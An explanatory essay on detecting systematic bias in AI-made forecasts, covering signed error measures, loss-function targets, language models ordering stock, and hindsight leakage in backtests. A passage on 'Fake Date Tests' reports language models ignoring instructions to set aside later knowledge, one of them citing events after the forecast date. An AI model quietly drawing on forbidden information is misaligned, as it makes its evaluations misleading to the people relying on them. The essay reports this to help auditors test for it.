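# Detecting systematic bias in forecasts produced or shaped by AI systems

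## What forecast bias is, and why one error measure cannot show it

A forecast is a statement about something not yet known, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, next month's sales, or the chance that a law passes by June. Every forecaster makes errors, and these cancel out over many forecasts if they fall above and below the truth about equally. A forecaster whose errors lean to one side has a systematic bias, meaning that the expected error is not zero, either overall or in a group of cases that someone could pick out in advance. A weather model that underestimates storm winds year after year is biased, and so is bakery software that keeps ordering too much bread.

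In discussions of AI, "bias" more often means unfair treatment of people by race, sex, age or some other social group. A credit model that overestimates the risk of default in one neighbourhood has a forecast bias that may also be unfair in this sense. But a wind forecast can be consistently too high without wronging any social group, and a lender whose forecasts have no systematic error can still treat applicants unfairly, for instance by holding some of them to a stricter cut-off. Error measures can detect forecast bias, but judging whether it is unfair also requires considering who is harmed and what they are owed.

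The AI system's role in the forecast also matters. Some systems issue the forecast themselves, as a weather app does when it gives tomorrow's high as 21 degrees. Others advise a person who makes the forecast. If a homeowner asks a chatbot how long a new kitchen will take and then tells the family six weeks, that estimate may reflect the chatbot's bias, the homeowner's, or both. Some forecasts also change the outcome. When a navigation app predicts a traffic jam, enough drivers may take another route that the jam never forms. Ordinary error measures are suited only to outcomes that the forecast does not affect, so an auditor who used one here would count a useful warning as an error.

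### Errors with a sign

A point forecast is a single number for an uncertain quantity. A probability forecast is a stated chance that an event will happen. Both yield errors in the same way. With f for the forecast and y for the outcome, the error is

e = f − y

so a positive error means the forecast was too high. A forecast of ten loaves against sales of eight has an error of +2. For a probability forecast, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a 70% forecast of rain has an error of −0.3 on a wet day and +0.7 on a dry one. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 misses by something, which is why a single one reveals nothing about bias.

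The order of subtraction varies between authors. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, subtracts the outcome from the forecast. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) and the workshop slides *Forecast Quality* (2026) subtract the forecast from the outcome. The slides therefore define bias as *minus* the mean error. Anyone who copies +3 from a published table without checking the convention may get the direction of the bias backwards.

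The sign also needs translating into the terms of the forecast. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six language models for the month in which particular scientific advances would become public. All six had positive mean errors, +9.5 months for GPT-5.4, and for a date "too high" means too late. (Every advance in the test had already happened, which may account for part of the lean: an advance that really does arrive in 2029 could not have been in the set.)

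Three averages of the errors do most of the work. Over n forecasts they are:

Mean error: ME = (1/n) Σ eᵢ

Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |eᵢ|

Mean squared error: MSE = (1/n) Σ eᵢ²

The mean error averages the errors with their signs, which estimates the bias. The mean absolute error ignores the signs and gives the typical size of a miss. The mean squared error also ignores the signs, and gives large misses extra weight. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the same units as the forecast.

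### A biased system that is more accurate

Suppose two systems forecast a bakery's daily sales, in loaves, over the same five days.

| | Errors | ME | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | +4, +2, +3, −1, +2 | 2 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| System B | +6, −6, +2, −2, 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 16 |

System A's forecasts are two loaves too high on average, but they are still closer to the truth than System B's. B's mean error is zero because an error of +6 offsets one of −6. A baker who compared only mean errors would therefore choose B and get the worse forecasts. Comparing mean absolute errors would lead the baker to A, but would not reveal that A over-orders, because its mean absolute error would still be 2.4 if every error had the opposite sign. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists to checking forecasts against observations, warns that compensating errors can give a bad forecast a mean error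 of zero.

The mean squared error ties the two faults together. Write each error as the mean error plus a deviation, eᵢ = ME + dᵢ. Squaring gives ME² + 2·ME·dᵢ + dᵢ². The deviations sum to zero, so the middle term vanishes on averaging, and

MSE = ME² + variance of the errors

For A that is 6.8 = 4 + 2.8, and for B it is 16 = 0 + 16. (The variance here divides by n. Many statistics packages divide by n − 1, which would give 3.5 for A and spoil the sum.)

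Splitting the error is useful because its two parts need different fixes. Bias accounts for more than half of A's mean squared error. If the baker had subtracted two loaves from every forecast, A's mean squared error would have been 2.8 and its mean absolute error 1.2. In practice the baker would have to estimate the correction from past days and apply it to new ones, so the gain would probably be smaller. No constant correction would reduce B's mean squared error.

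Some AI weather models make errors that are almost all in one direction. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) checked forecasts of tropical cyclone winds in 2025 from AIFS, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The mean absolute error was 28.9 knots and the mean error was −28.8 knots, about 53 kilometres an hour too low. The mean absolute error is always at least as large as the size of the mean error, and the two are equal only when no errors have opposite signs, so AIFS hardly ever overestimated the wind by much. The model's grid is too coarse to capture the core of a storm, and its training blurs the detail that remains. Allen and colleagues then added a learned correction to each forecast, which reduced the mean absolute error to 10.8 knots and brought the mean error to −1.9 knots.

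AI models commonly underestimate the intensity of cyclones. *DaYu-TC* (2026), which presents another cyclone system, still describes the problem as persistent. Its regional model lowers the RMSE of three other AI models' wind forecasts by 22.6% to 28.6%. This makes the forecasts more accurate, but RMSE can fall because of less bias, less scatter, or both, and the signed errors are needed to tell which.

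Bias in probability forecasts can matter even when it accounts for a small part of the squared error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three language models, all since superseded. The mean errors were +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude Sonnet and +0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which means that GPT-4o's probabilities averaged about 12 percentage points above the share of questions that resolved "yes". The questions had already resolved, and Spiro flagged 27% of them because their answers were probably in the models' training data, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

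The mean squared error of probability forecasts is called the Brier score. GPT-4o's was 0.183, of which squared bias accounts for 0.014, or about 8%. The rest is variance, some of it unavoidable because outcomes of 0 and 1 scatter around even a perfect probability. The Brier score alone therefore doesn't show that the model overestimates. *OptimismBench* (2026) makes the same point about calibration error, a common measure of the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Calibration error pools the gaps without their signs, so a model with a given score could be optimistic, pessimistic or neither.

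### When opposite leans cancel

The mean error can also miss systematic bias. Suppose a system forecasts 5 too high on every weekday case and 5 too low on every weekend case, with equal numbers of each. The overall mean error is zero, although every forecast is wrong by 5 in a predictable direction. Decomposing the mean squared error into squared mean error and variance gives 25 = 0 + 25, which counts the whole error as variance, as if it were scatter. The overall mean error is also a weighted average of the group means, so it changes with the mix of cases. If weekday cases rise to 70% of the total, it becomes +2 even though the errors within each group are the same as before.

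The corrected cyclone forecasts show a milder version of this problem. Allen and colleagues found a global mean error of −1.9 knots, but the mean error was +1.5 knots in the West Pacific and −9.7 knots in the Southern Hemisphere. The mean absolute error in the Southern Hemisphere was 10.7 knots, so nearly all of the remaining error there is underestimation. A forecaster in Madagascar who relied on the global figure would think the bias was mostly gone.

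Language models also have biases in both directions. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on surveys of American households, on topics from spending and wages to expected inflation. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had numeric errors about 12% smaller than those of a baseline that assumes no change. That figure measures the size of the errors but not their direction. The models overestimated on some tasks and underestimated on others, and they overestimated most when asked how households respond to a policy or a shock. In one task, they had to predict what share of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household answered 5%, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. An economist who used these models to simulate a tax cut could badly overstate the extra spending, even if their average score across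 tasks was good.

Splitting forecasts into groups can make them look biased when they are not. The official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, which human forecasters make, had a mean error of only +0.6 knots in the comparison by Allen and colleagues. For storms in rapid intensification, whose winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day, the mean error was −19.7 knots. Part of that error may be real bias, but the group includes only storms that turned out to strengthen fast, and selecting high outcomes makes the mean error more negative for any forecaster. For example, a forecast of 3.5 for the roll of a fair die is unbiased, yet its mean error among rolls of five and six is −2. Groups should be based on what the forecaster could know at the time, such as the ocean basin, the season or the storm's current wind speed. Pooling groups can hide differences between them, as *Forecast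 verification* points out, but each group needs enough cases to give reliable figures.

### Percentage errors near zero

Analysts often divide each error by the outcome so that they can compare errors across large and small quantities. A forecast of 102 loaves against sales of 100 is then 2% too high, and a forecast of 3 against sales of 1 is 200% too high, though both miss by two loaves. When sales are zero, the percentage is undefined. Hyndman and Koehler give two ordinary series that contain exact zeros, the monthly stock returns of Disney and the sales of an industrial lubricant, and several standard measures are infinite or undefined on them.

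Small outcomes distort the average more subtly, because their percentage errors dominate it. Using the die again, *Error measures* calculates the mean absolute percentage error of several constant forecasts: 71% for the unbiased 3.5, 61% for 3, and 52% for 2. The measure therefore favors low forecasts. Keeping the signs does not fix the problem. The average *signed* percentage error of the unbiased 3.5 is about +43%, because a roll of one counts as +250% while a roll of six counts as only −42%. An auditor who used that average to test for bias would wrongly flag the unbiased forecast and pass a forecast of about 2.45, which is more than a full point too low.

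It is safer to divide by a quantity that one small outcome cannot shrink. Hyndman and Koehler divide by the mean absolute error, on past data, of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. Huang and colleagues divide the sum of the signed errors by the total absolute error of their no-change baseline, which lets them compare bias in wage forecasts with bias in spending forecasts.

### What an audit has to report

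"System A runs two loaves a day too high" gives the direction and size of the error, but not how well five days of data support it. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a conventional 95% interval for A's true mean error runs from about −0.3 to +4.3, so the apparent bias might be due to chance. For B, the interval runs from about −5.6 to +5.6. B's mean error of exactly zero is therefore weak evidence, and is compatible with a larger bias than A appears to have. An audit should report this interval and the number of cases beside every mean error. It should also identify the cases affected, since a bias confined to the Southern Hemisphere calls for a different response from one that affects every forecast.

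Error measures also leave out what each error costs. If an unsold loaf costs the bakery 1 euro and a lost sale costs 3, the five days cost 14 euros with System A and 32 with System B. If an unsold loaf costs 3 euros and a lost sale costs 1, A costs 34 euros and B costs 32, so the system with the larger average miss is cheaper. *Forecast Quality* notes that a retailer whose forecast is always too low will repeatedly have empty shelves. A bias can also be deliberate. *Forecast verification* accepts that when a missed event is very costly, as with fog at an airport, forecasters may be right to predict it too often and tolerate the false alarms. An audit of such a service would find a bias, and would have to weigh the cost of the false alarms against the cost of fog that was not forecast.

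## Deciding which target the forecast should hit

A bakery that loses 3 euros on every missed sale and 1 euro on every unsold loaf should bake more than it expects to sell. If its software recommends 110 loaves on days when sales average 100, the mean error is +10 loaves, which may be what the owner wanted. Before calling a forecast too high, an auditor needs to know which feature of the uncertain outcome the system was supposed to report.

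That feature is often the mean, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It may instead be the median, which the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall below, or some other quantile. For example, the outcome has a 75% chance of falling below the 75% quantile. The mean and the median are the same in a symmetric distribution, but costs, delays and rainfall usually have a long upper tail, where a few very large outcomes pull the mean above the median.

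### How the error measure sets the target

A loss function assigns a cost to each error. A model trained on a loss function learns to give the forecast with the lowest expected cost, so the choice of loss decides the target even if nobody thought about targets. Write x for the forecast, Y for the outcome and μ for the mean of Y. For squared error,

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − μ)² + variance of Y

The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero when x = μ. The mean therefore minimises squared error.

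For absolute error, imagine raising the forecast by one small step. The error grows by that step if the outcome lies below the forecast and shrinks by the same amount if it lies above. Raising the forecast pays as long as the outcome is more likely to be above it, and stops paying at the median. (For a yes/no event the median is 0 or 1, which makes absolute error a poor measure for probabilities.)

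Now let each unit too high cost a and each unit too low cost b. One more step up adds a with probability P(Y ≤ x) and saves b with probability P(Y > x). The two balance when

P(Y ≤ x) = b / (a + b)

so the best forecast is a quantile. For the bakery it is 3/(1 + 3), the 75% quantile.

The targets can lie far apart. Suppose the cost of a repair, in thousands of euros, is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The median cost is e³, about 20.1, and the mean is e^3.5, about 33.1. A forecaster who knows this distribution perfectly would still give a different number under each loss:

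| Loss | Best forecast | Mean error | Chance that the forecast is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute percentage error | 7.4 | −25.7 | 16% |
| Absolute error | 20.1 (median) | −13.0 | 50% |
| Squared error | 33.1 (mean) | 0 | 69% |
| Linear, too low costs three times as much | 39.4 (75% quantile) | +6.3 | 75% |

A system perfectly trained on absolute error thus forecasts the median perfectly but is badly biased as a forecast of the mean, with a mean error of about −13. Half its forecasts are too high and half too low, but the low ones miss by more on average. To test it as a median forecast, an auditor would count the errors on each side instead of averaging them. The same bias appears when developers train a model with squared error on the logarithm of cost and then convert its forecasts back to euros, because in this example the conversion turns the mean of the logarithms into the median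 cost.

This mismatch of targets can still cause harm. A median forecast, which the bill is equally likely to exceed or fall below, may suit a homeowner paying for one repair. But a city that sets its budget by adding up 100 such forecasts will put aside about 2.0 million euros against an expected bill of 3.3 million, because medians, unlike means, generally do not add up across repairs. If the costs are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.43 million, so the budget is three standard deviations below the expected bill. The city could convert each median into a mean by multiplying it by e^0.5, about 1.65, but this works only if the estimate of the spread is right. Training the system on squared error in euros would be more direct.

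### Naming the target in advance

Evaluators often ask for "a forecast" and choose an error measure afterwards. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulation to show what can go wrong. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset's value 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows how the simulation generates the values and always gives the true mean. The "optimist" always answers 5 and the "pessimist" always answers 0.05. The statistician does best on squared error, with 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. The pessimist does best on absolute error, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and does best by a wide margin on percentage error. The optimist does best on a fourth measure, which divides each error by the forecast.

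The statistician lost on absolute error because she reported means to an evaluator who was scoring medians. When Gneiting showed her the scoring rule first, she reported the median, less than half her earlier figure, and her absolute error fell to 0.86. He concludes that an evaluator must either disclose the scoring function in advance, or name the target in advance and use a scoring function that is *consistent* for it, meaning that reporting the target gives the best expected score. Otherwise, a poor score may reflect a misunderstanding about the question.

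Using several measures at once doesn't solve this. Gneiting points to the US Census Bureau's plan to judge its population estimates by both root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. No single set of estimates can be best on both, because the two measures have different targets. Percentage error remains popular even though it favours low forecasts. Gneiting cites a 2007 survey of organisations in which 44% of respondents used it.

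Someone who asks a chatbot what a new kitchen will cost usually doesn't specify a target either. They could request the mean by asking "What would the average cost be over many kitchens like this one?" or the median by asking "What figure is the bill equally likely to be above or below?" When only old forecasts survive, an auditor can try to infer the target from them. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) developed tests for this and found that the US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of economic output fit the mean best, while people's forecasts of their own income fit the mode, the single most likely value.

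The direction of the bias also helps show whether a forecast confused the median with the mean. When a distribution has a long upper tail, reporting the median instead of the mean makes forecasts too low on average. Dates usually have such a tail, since long delays are easier to imagine than equally large early arrivals. Confusing the two would therefore be an unlikely reason for the late dates that Wu and colleagues got from language models.

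### Leaning on purpose

Some forecasters deliberately forecast too high or too low because errors in one direction hurt them more. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied 108 professional forecasters of growth in nominal US output. Ninety of them were too low on average, and the mean forecast was about 0.6 percentage points a year below the outcome. Many of these forecasters would count as irrational under the usual tests, meaning that they failed to use information they had. But those tests assume squared-error loss, which penalizes a forecast that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount.

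In *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002), Elliott and his colleagues treated the relative loss from the two errors as unknown and looked for the ratio that would make each person's forecasts optimal. With equal losses, between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters failed the test at the 5% level, depending on which past information it used. With unequal losses allowed, the failures in most versions of the test fell to about the 5% expected by chance. The difference required was modest, with a typical forecaster behaving as if being too high were one and a half times as bad as being too low.

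Elliott and colleagues limit the biases that a cost ratio can excuse by requiring a single ratio to fit whatever the forecaster knew beforehand. Without that requirement, the maker of a forecast that is too high on 90% of days could always claim that being too low costs nine times as much. Suppose bakery software is too high on 75% of all days, which suits a ratio of 3 to 1. If it is too high on 95% of days after strong sales and 55% of days after weak ones, the implied ratios are 19 to 1 and about 1.2 to 1. Unless the costs really change with the previous day's sales, the software is misusing that information.

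This reply works only in part. Elliott and his colleagues concede that their test has little power on short records, and some of their forecasters had supplied only 20 quarters of data, so passing it is weak evidence of rationality. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015) raise a deeper problem in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*. Many loss functions share the same target, so forecasts and outcomes can at best identify the target, never the loss function behind it. Schmidt and his colleagues let the target vary with circumstances and found that Federal Reserve output forecasts and European rainfall forecasts tended to exaggerate ahead of extreme events, though someone could devise a loss function to justify that too.

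An operator who justifies a biased forecast by saying that errors in one direction cost more should therefore produce evidence from outside the forecast record, such as the margin on a lost sale or a target written down before the results came in. Purpose-built AI forecasting models have an advantage here, because their developers can show an auditor the loss function used in training. A general chatbot has no comparable record of what its answer to a forecasting question was meant to minimise.

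### Exaggerated chances of rain

Some weather forecasters deliberately overstate the chance of rain, a well-known practice called wet bias. Eric Floehr, who began collecting American forecasts in 2002, found that it rained only about 5% of the time when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance. Its 70% forecasts were accurate, and the National Weather Service's forecasts showed no such bias. The Weather Channel has admitted exaggerating low chances because viewers treat a small chance as none and are angry when it rains.

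Exaggerating the chance of rain has a similar motive to the bakery's, but it is harder to defend. A baker can ask for the 75% quantile, and a forecast of that quantile can be exactly right. A stated 20% chance of rain has only one meaning, and it is wrong if rain follows 5% of the time. The exaggeration also builds a guess about how bad rain would be for one group into a number that everyone uses. For a builder who can prevent 1,000 euros of rain damage by spending 100 euros on covers, covering the site is worthwhile when the chance of rain exceeds 10%. If the forecast says 20% but the true chance is 5%, the builder pays 100 euros to avoid an expected loss of 50. An accurate probability would let both the builder and the anxious viewer apply their own thresholds.

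### Language models ordering stock

Researchers seldom know a forecaster's true costs, but in the newsvendor problem they set the costs themselves. A seller must order stock before knowing demand, and loses the profit on each missed sale and the purchase price of each unsold unit. The best order is the quantile of demand given by the cost formula above, so researchers can measure any bias against a known answer.

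In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested three language models, all since superseded, on this problem. Each unit sold for 12 francs, and demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. At a purchase price of 3 francs, a missed sale costs 9 francs and an unsold unit costs 3, so the best order is the 75% quantile, 225. At a purchase price of 9 francs, those costs are reversed, so the best order is the 25% quantile, 75. The models were given everything needed to work out the best order except the formula, and played 15 rounds with feedback. The table shows their average orders, with the error (order minus best order) in brackets, alongside results from an earlier experiment on people.

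| | Purchase price 3 (best order 225) | Purchase price 9 (best order 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 (−43) | 175 (+100) |
| GPT-4o | 176 (−49) | 169 (+94) |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 (−77) | 158 (+83) |
| People | 177 (−48) | 134 (+59) |

An auditor who compared GPT-4's orders with average demand, about 150, would conclude that they were too high in both cases and miss the under-ordering at the lower price. Assuming a different loss function can't excuse the errors, because the prompt gave the costs and told the models to maximise profit. Risk aversion might explain ordering fewer than 225, but it would also push orders below 75. GPT-4 instead ordered at roughly the 60% quantile of demand both times, as if the costs had barely changed.

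When Liu and colleagues switched to a skewed distribution of demand, GPT-4 ordered 168 at the lower price, close to the best order of 165. This was probably luck, because across all six combinations of price and distribution its average orders stayed between 163 and 183, while the best order ranged from 75 to 225.

In another test, the prompt included the formula and demand ranged from 901 to 1,200. GPT-4o's orders averaged within about one unit of the best order. GPT-4 came within 14 units, though it sometimes calculated the right answer and then adjusted it. LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,000 units at both prices, which was 123 units too low at the lower price.

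Newer models can have the same weakness. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested Gemini 3 Flash on 1,320 multi-period stock-ordering problems. As the best quantile rose from 50% to 95%, the share of periods in which the model had stock left over rose only from 73.6% to 76.4%. When the model forecast demand and a formula chose the order, the share rose from 58.6% to 69.1%. Delivery delays keep this share from matching the quantile exactly, so the change is more informative than the level.

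Separating the forecast from the order also raised profits when deliveries arrived on schedule. On simulated demand, a model combined with an ordering formula earned 71% of an idealised maximum profit, against 63% for the model alone. When deliveries could be late or lost, which the formula did not allow for, the combination earned 22% and the model alone 35%.

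## Assembling forecasts free of hindsight and selection

Suppose the bakery's owner has chosen the 75% quantile as the target and wants to know whether the software hits it. Comparing last year's forecasts with last year's sales could make the software look unbiased even if the forecasts the bakers used were biased. The manager may have deleted forecasts that looked absurd. The vendor may also have replaced the software in June and filled in the spring with forecasts from the new version, which had been trained on the spring's sales. The safest record is one that the auditor starts now, before the outcomes exist.

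### Keeping the record

Each forecast needs a timestamp earlier than the outcome, ideally from a system the forecaster cannot edit. For a language model, the auditor should also save the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, any search results the model used, and the rule for combining repeated answers. Companies often update the model behind a product name. Each version's forecasts should be analyzed as a separate series, because opposite biases in two versions could cancel out if they were pooled.

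Withdrawn forecasts should stay in the record. Suppose 100 forecasts have a mean error of +2, and a manager removes ten that look too high, whose mean error is +11. The other 90 have a mean error of +1, so the measured bias halves although the system has not changed. Missing forecasts can also distort the measured bias if a system tends to fail or refuse on unusual days. An auditor cannot calculate the error of a missing forecast, but can report how many are missing and when. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) studied economic forecasts by language models. The models sometimes cited too little data and returned "N/A" or zero, and Eliseev and Seleznev kept those answers in the sample.

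The rules for settling outcomes also have to be set before the outcomes are known. "Will the law pass by June?" could refer to a vote in one chamber, votes in both, or a signature, and anyone who picks the meaning afterwards can make a wrong forecast count as correct. The rules should state the source, the deadline and how late or disputed results will be treated.

Agencies revise economic statistics, so the auditor must also choose which release to score forecasts against. If a model forecasts growth of 2.0%, the first release is 1.8% and the revised figure is 2.4%, the error is +0.2 percentage points against the first and −0.4 against the second. A trader who acts on the day's announcement needs the first release, while a central bank that wants to know how fast the economy grew may prefer the revised figure. Either is acceptable if the auditor chooses it in advance and uses it consistently.

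The data used to make a forecast must be the figures available on the forecast date, which can be hard to find. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a model tested on their data would be given signs of trouble that investors at the time could not see.

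### How hindsight reaches a backtest

Live forecasts can take years to resolve, so researchers often run a backtest instead. They ask a model to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. The results are useful only if there is no leakage, meaning that no information about the outcomes reaches the model.

Training data are the most direct source of leakage, since a model that has read the result of an election can recall it instead of forecasting it. Testing a model only on events after its stated knowledge cutoff helps, but its training data may include later material. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to November 15, though it may have guessed the date from earlier reports. They suggest testing only on events at least a few months after the stated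 cutoff, or only on events after the model's release.

Search results can also leak the answer, even with a date filter. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to January–September 2024 and got a page, supposedly from that January, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Later events can also affect how today's search engine ranks old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

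The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest because it has resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way. Their remedy is to include a question only if the researcher could have verified the answer by now, whatever it turned out to be. Questions written afterwards from news reports are skewed towards "yes", because news reports mostly cover events that happened. Unless the writer adds enough questions with the answer "no", even a well-calibrated model will seem to give probabilities that are too low.

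Leakage usually makes a biased model look less biased. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat it as a pull toward the truth. Let h be the forecast the model would make honestly, y the outcome, and w the strength of the leak, from 0 to 1. The model then reports

f = (1 − w)h + wy

Subtracting y from both sides gives

f − y = (1 − w)(h − y)

Each error shrinks but keeps its sign. If w is 0.5 on every question, honest probabilities that are 12 percentage points too high will appear only 6 points too high. The model's Brier score falls by 75%, because squaring the errors also squares the factor of one half. The overestimates that Spiro found on 568 resolved questions may be too small for this reason.

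Uneven leakage can instead create a bias. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to each of a set of events, and half of them happen, so its mean error is zero. If only the events that happened made the news, only they can leak. With w at 0.5, the model's probabilities for those events rise to 75%, the others stay at 50%, and its mean error becomes +12.5 points.

### Testing for leakage

Many researchers tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev tested whether this works. They gave three language models the US interest rate, growth and inflation as of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and asked for forecasts one year ahead. The prompt told the models not to use any knowledge from the three years before the forecast date or later, apart from the figures supplied. Eliseev and Seleznev then repeated each request with the same figures but changed the date to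 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction would have the same figures and the same general knowledge of economics in both cases, so its forecasts should follow the same distribution. They collected 100 answers for each version, and all three models failed the test on all three variables.

With figures from November 2008, for example, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake one, mostly because they recognised the start of a recession. A forecaster working in November 2008 would also have known about the recession, so this result shows that the models broke the rule, but not that they used knowledge of later events. In a second version of the test, which allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, one model clearly did use such knowledge when Qwen3, forecasting inflation from August 2008, cited the sharp drop in oil prices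 in late 2008 and early 2009.

Such admissions were rare, so an auditor cannot rely on a model's explanations. A model could also fail the test because it reacts to the date itself, and Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month. But when Eliseev and Seleznev compared different future dates, most of the differences were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. A model could also pass while using forbidden knowledge, if it used that knowledge equally under both dates. The three models date from 2025 and answer without extended reasoning. Newer ones may follow instructions better, but an auditor should not assume so.

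Another common check compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, and treats better scores before the cutoff as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison for five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have memorised the answers, yet four of the five did better on the earlier questions and so failed the check. The likely reason is that training data goes stale, which makes it less useful for forecasting later events than those just after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

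Outside information can separate the effect of leakage from that of stale knowledge. Knowledge should go stale gradually, whereas memorised answers end at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at a known cutoff suggests leakage. The auditor can also find a second model that cannot have seen the answers but goes stale at the same rate, and subtract its change in score from the first model's. If this shows that leakage lowered the average Brier score by 0.03, the auditor would adjust a measured score of 0.15 to 0.18.

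Zhang and Stadie tested the method by planting leakage. They trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The method detected the jump at the right date.

Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 gave the clearest result. Its error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), relative to forecasts that two older OpenAI models had made in real time. Relative to other companies' models, the jump was only 0.034, which could be chance. Three other leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs, but the test could easily have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, which would be large for a Brier score.

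The adjusted score still measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show the direction of the errors. An auditor checking for bias would have to look for a jump in the signed errors at the cutoff, where the sample may be small. The GPT-5.5 result is based on 60 questions on one side of the cutoff and 339 on the other.

### Forecasting before the answer exists

A live test avoids leaked outcomes altogether. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called LiveMacroEval, which covers sixteen US economic indicators, including growth, inflation and unemployment. For six months, four language models with web search estimated each indicator every hour, from the last week of the period it covered until the official release. A fixed prompt gave the exact definition, the unit and the form of the answer. When the researchers let the models continue for five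 days after a release, the estimates jumped to the published figure, so a backtest with web search would have measured how well the models could look up the answer.

The best model, GPT-5, roughly tied with the median forecast of professional economists on the main score, which weights errors by how strongly each indicator moves share prices. A second score measures the returns from simulated bets. Neither score shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low. An auditor could check this from the saved forecasts, but six months yield only about six releases of each monthly indicator. Hundreds of hourly estimates made before the same release are all tested against one outcome, so they are far from independent.

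Live models can also read other people's forecasts. If a model copies the economists' consensus, any bias it shows is theirs. Zhao and colleagues found no evidence of copying in three tests, but an auditor should still check for it in any system with web search.

### When the outcome picks the cases

Even a perfect live record will mislead an auditor who selects cases by outcome. After a flood or a financial crash, people ask who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that if forecasters are judged only after disasters, they benefit from always predicting disaster.

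As the die example showed, selecting high outcomes makes even an unbiased forecast look too low. The effect can be large when the forecaster is skilled. Let the outcome be y = s + n, where s is the signal a forecaster can know, n is unknowable noise, and the two are independent standard normal variables. The ideal forecast of the mean is f = s, and its error, f − y = −n, averages zero.

Now keep only the cases with outcomes above 2, about 8% of the total. These outcomes are high partly because of the signal and partly because of the noise. Since the two have equal variance, each contributes half of the outcome on average, and so

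E[f − y | y] = −y/2

The average outcome among these cases is about 2.64, so the mean error is about −1.3. An auditor would conclude that the forecast badly underestimates extremes, although no one could improve on it with the information available. The effect is smaller when the outcome is more predictable. If the noise had a tenth of the signal's variance, the average error would be −y/11.

Comparing two forecasters only on cases with extreme outcomes can also make the worse one look better. Lerch and colleagues simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

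Grouping cases by the forecast instead fixes this. In the example above, the noise is independent of the forecast, so the mean error among cases with *forecasts* above 2 is zero, as it should be. A forecaster who exaggerated would have a positive mean error among those cases.

### Late dates for scientific advances

Language models predicted dates that were too late in CUSP, a test by Wu and colleagues, and this kind of selection may be part of the reason. CUSP draws on 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and asks for dates only for advances that did occur. GPT-5.4's predictions were late by 9.5 months on average. Its knowledge ends in August 2025, so the advances behind that average all appeared within about seven months after that.

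If each advance in a field is equally likely to appear at any time in the next 24 months, the ideal mean forecast for each is 12 months. Advances that appear within the first seven months take 3.5 months on average, so in a test that includes only these, the ideal forecast is 8.5 months too late on average. The 24-month window is an assumption, but the example shows that selection alone could produce an error about as large as GPT-5.4's.

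Selection explains the differences between models less convincingly. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 have cutoffs two months apart and were tested on nearly the same advances, yet their mean errors were +35.9 and +4.9 months. At least one of them probably has a real bias. CUSP is therefore some evidence that models differ in how late they predict advances, but it cannot show that models in general predict them too late.

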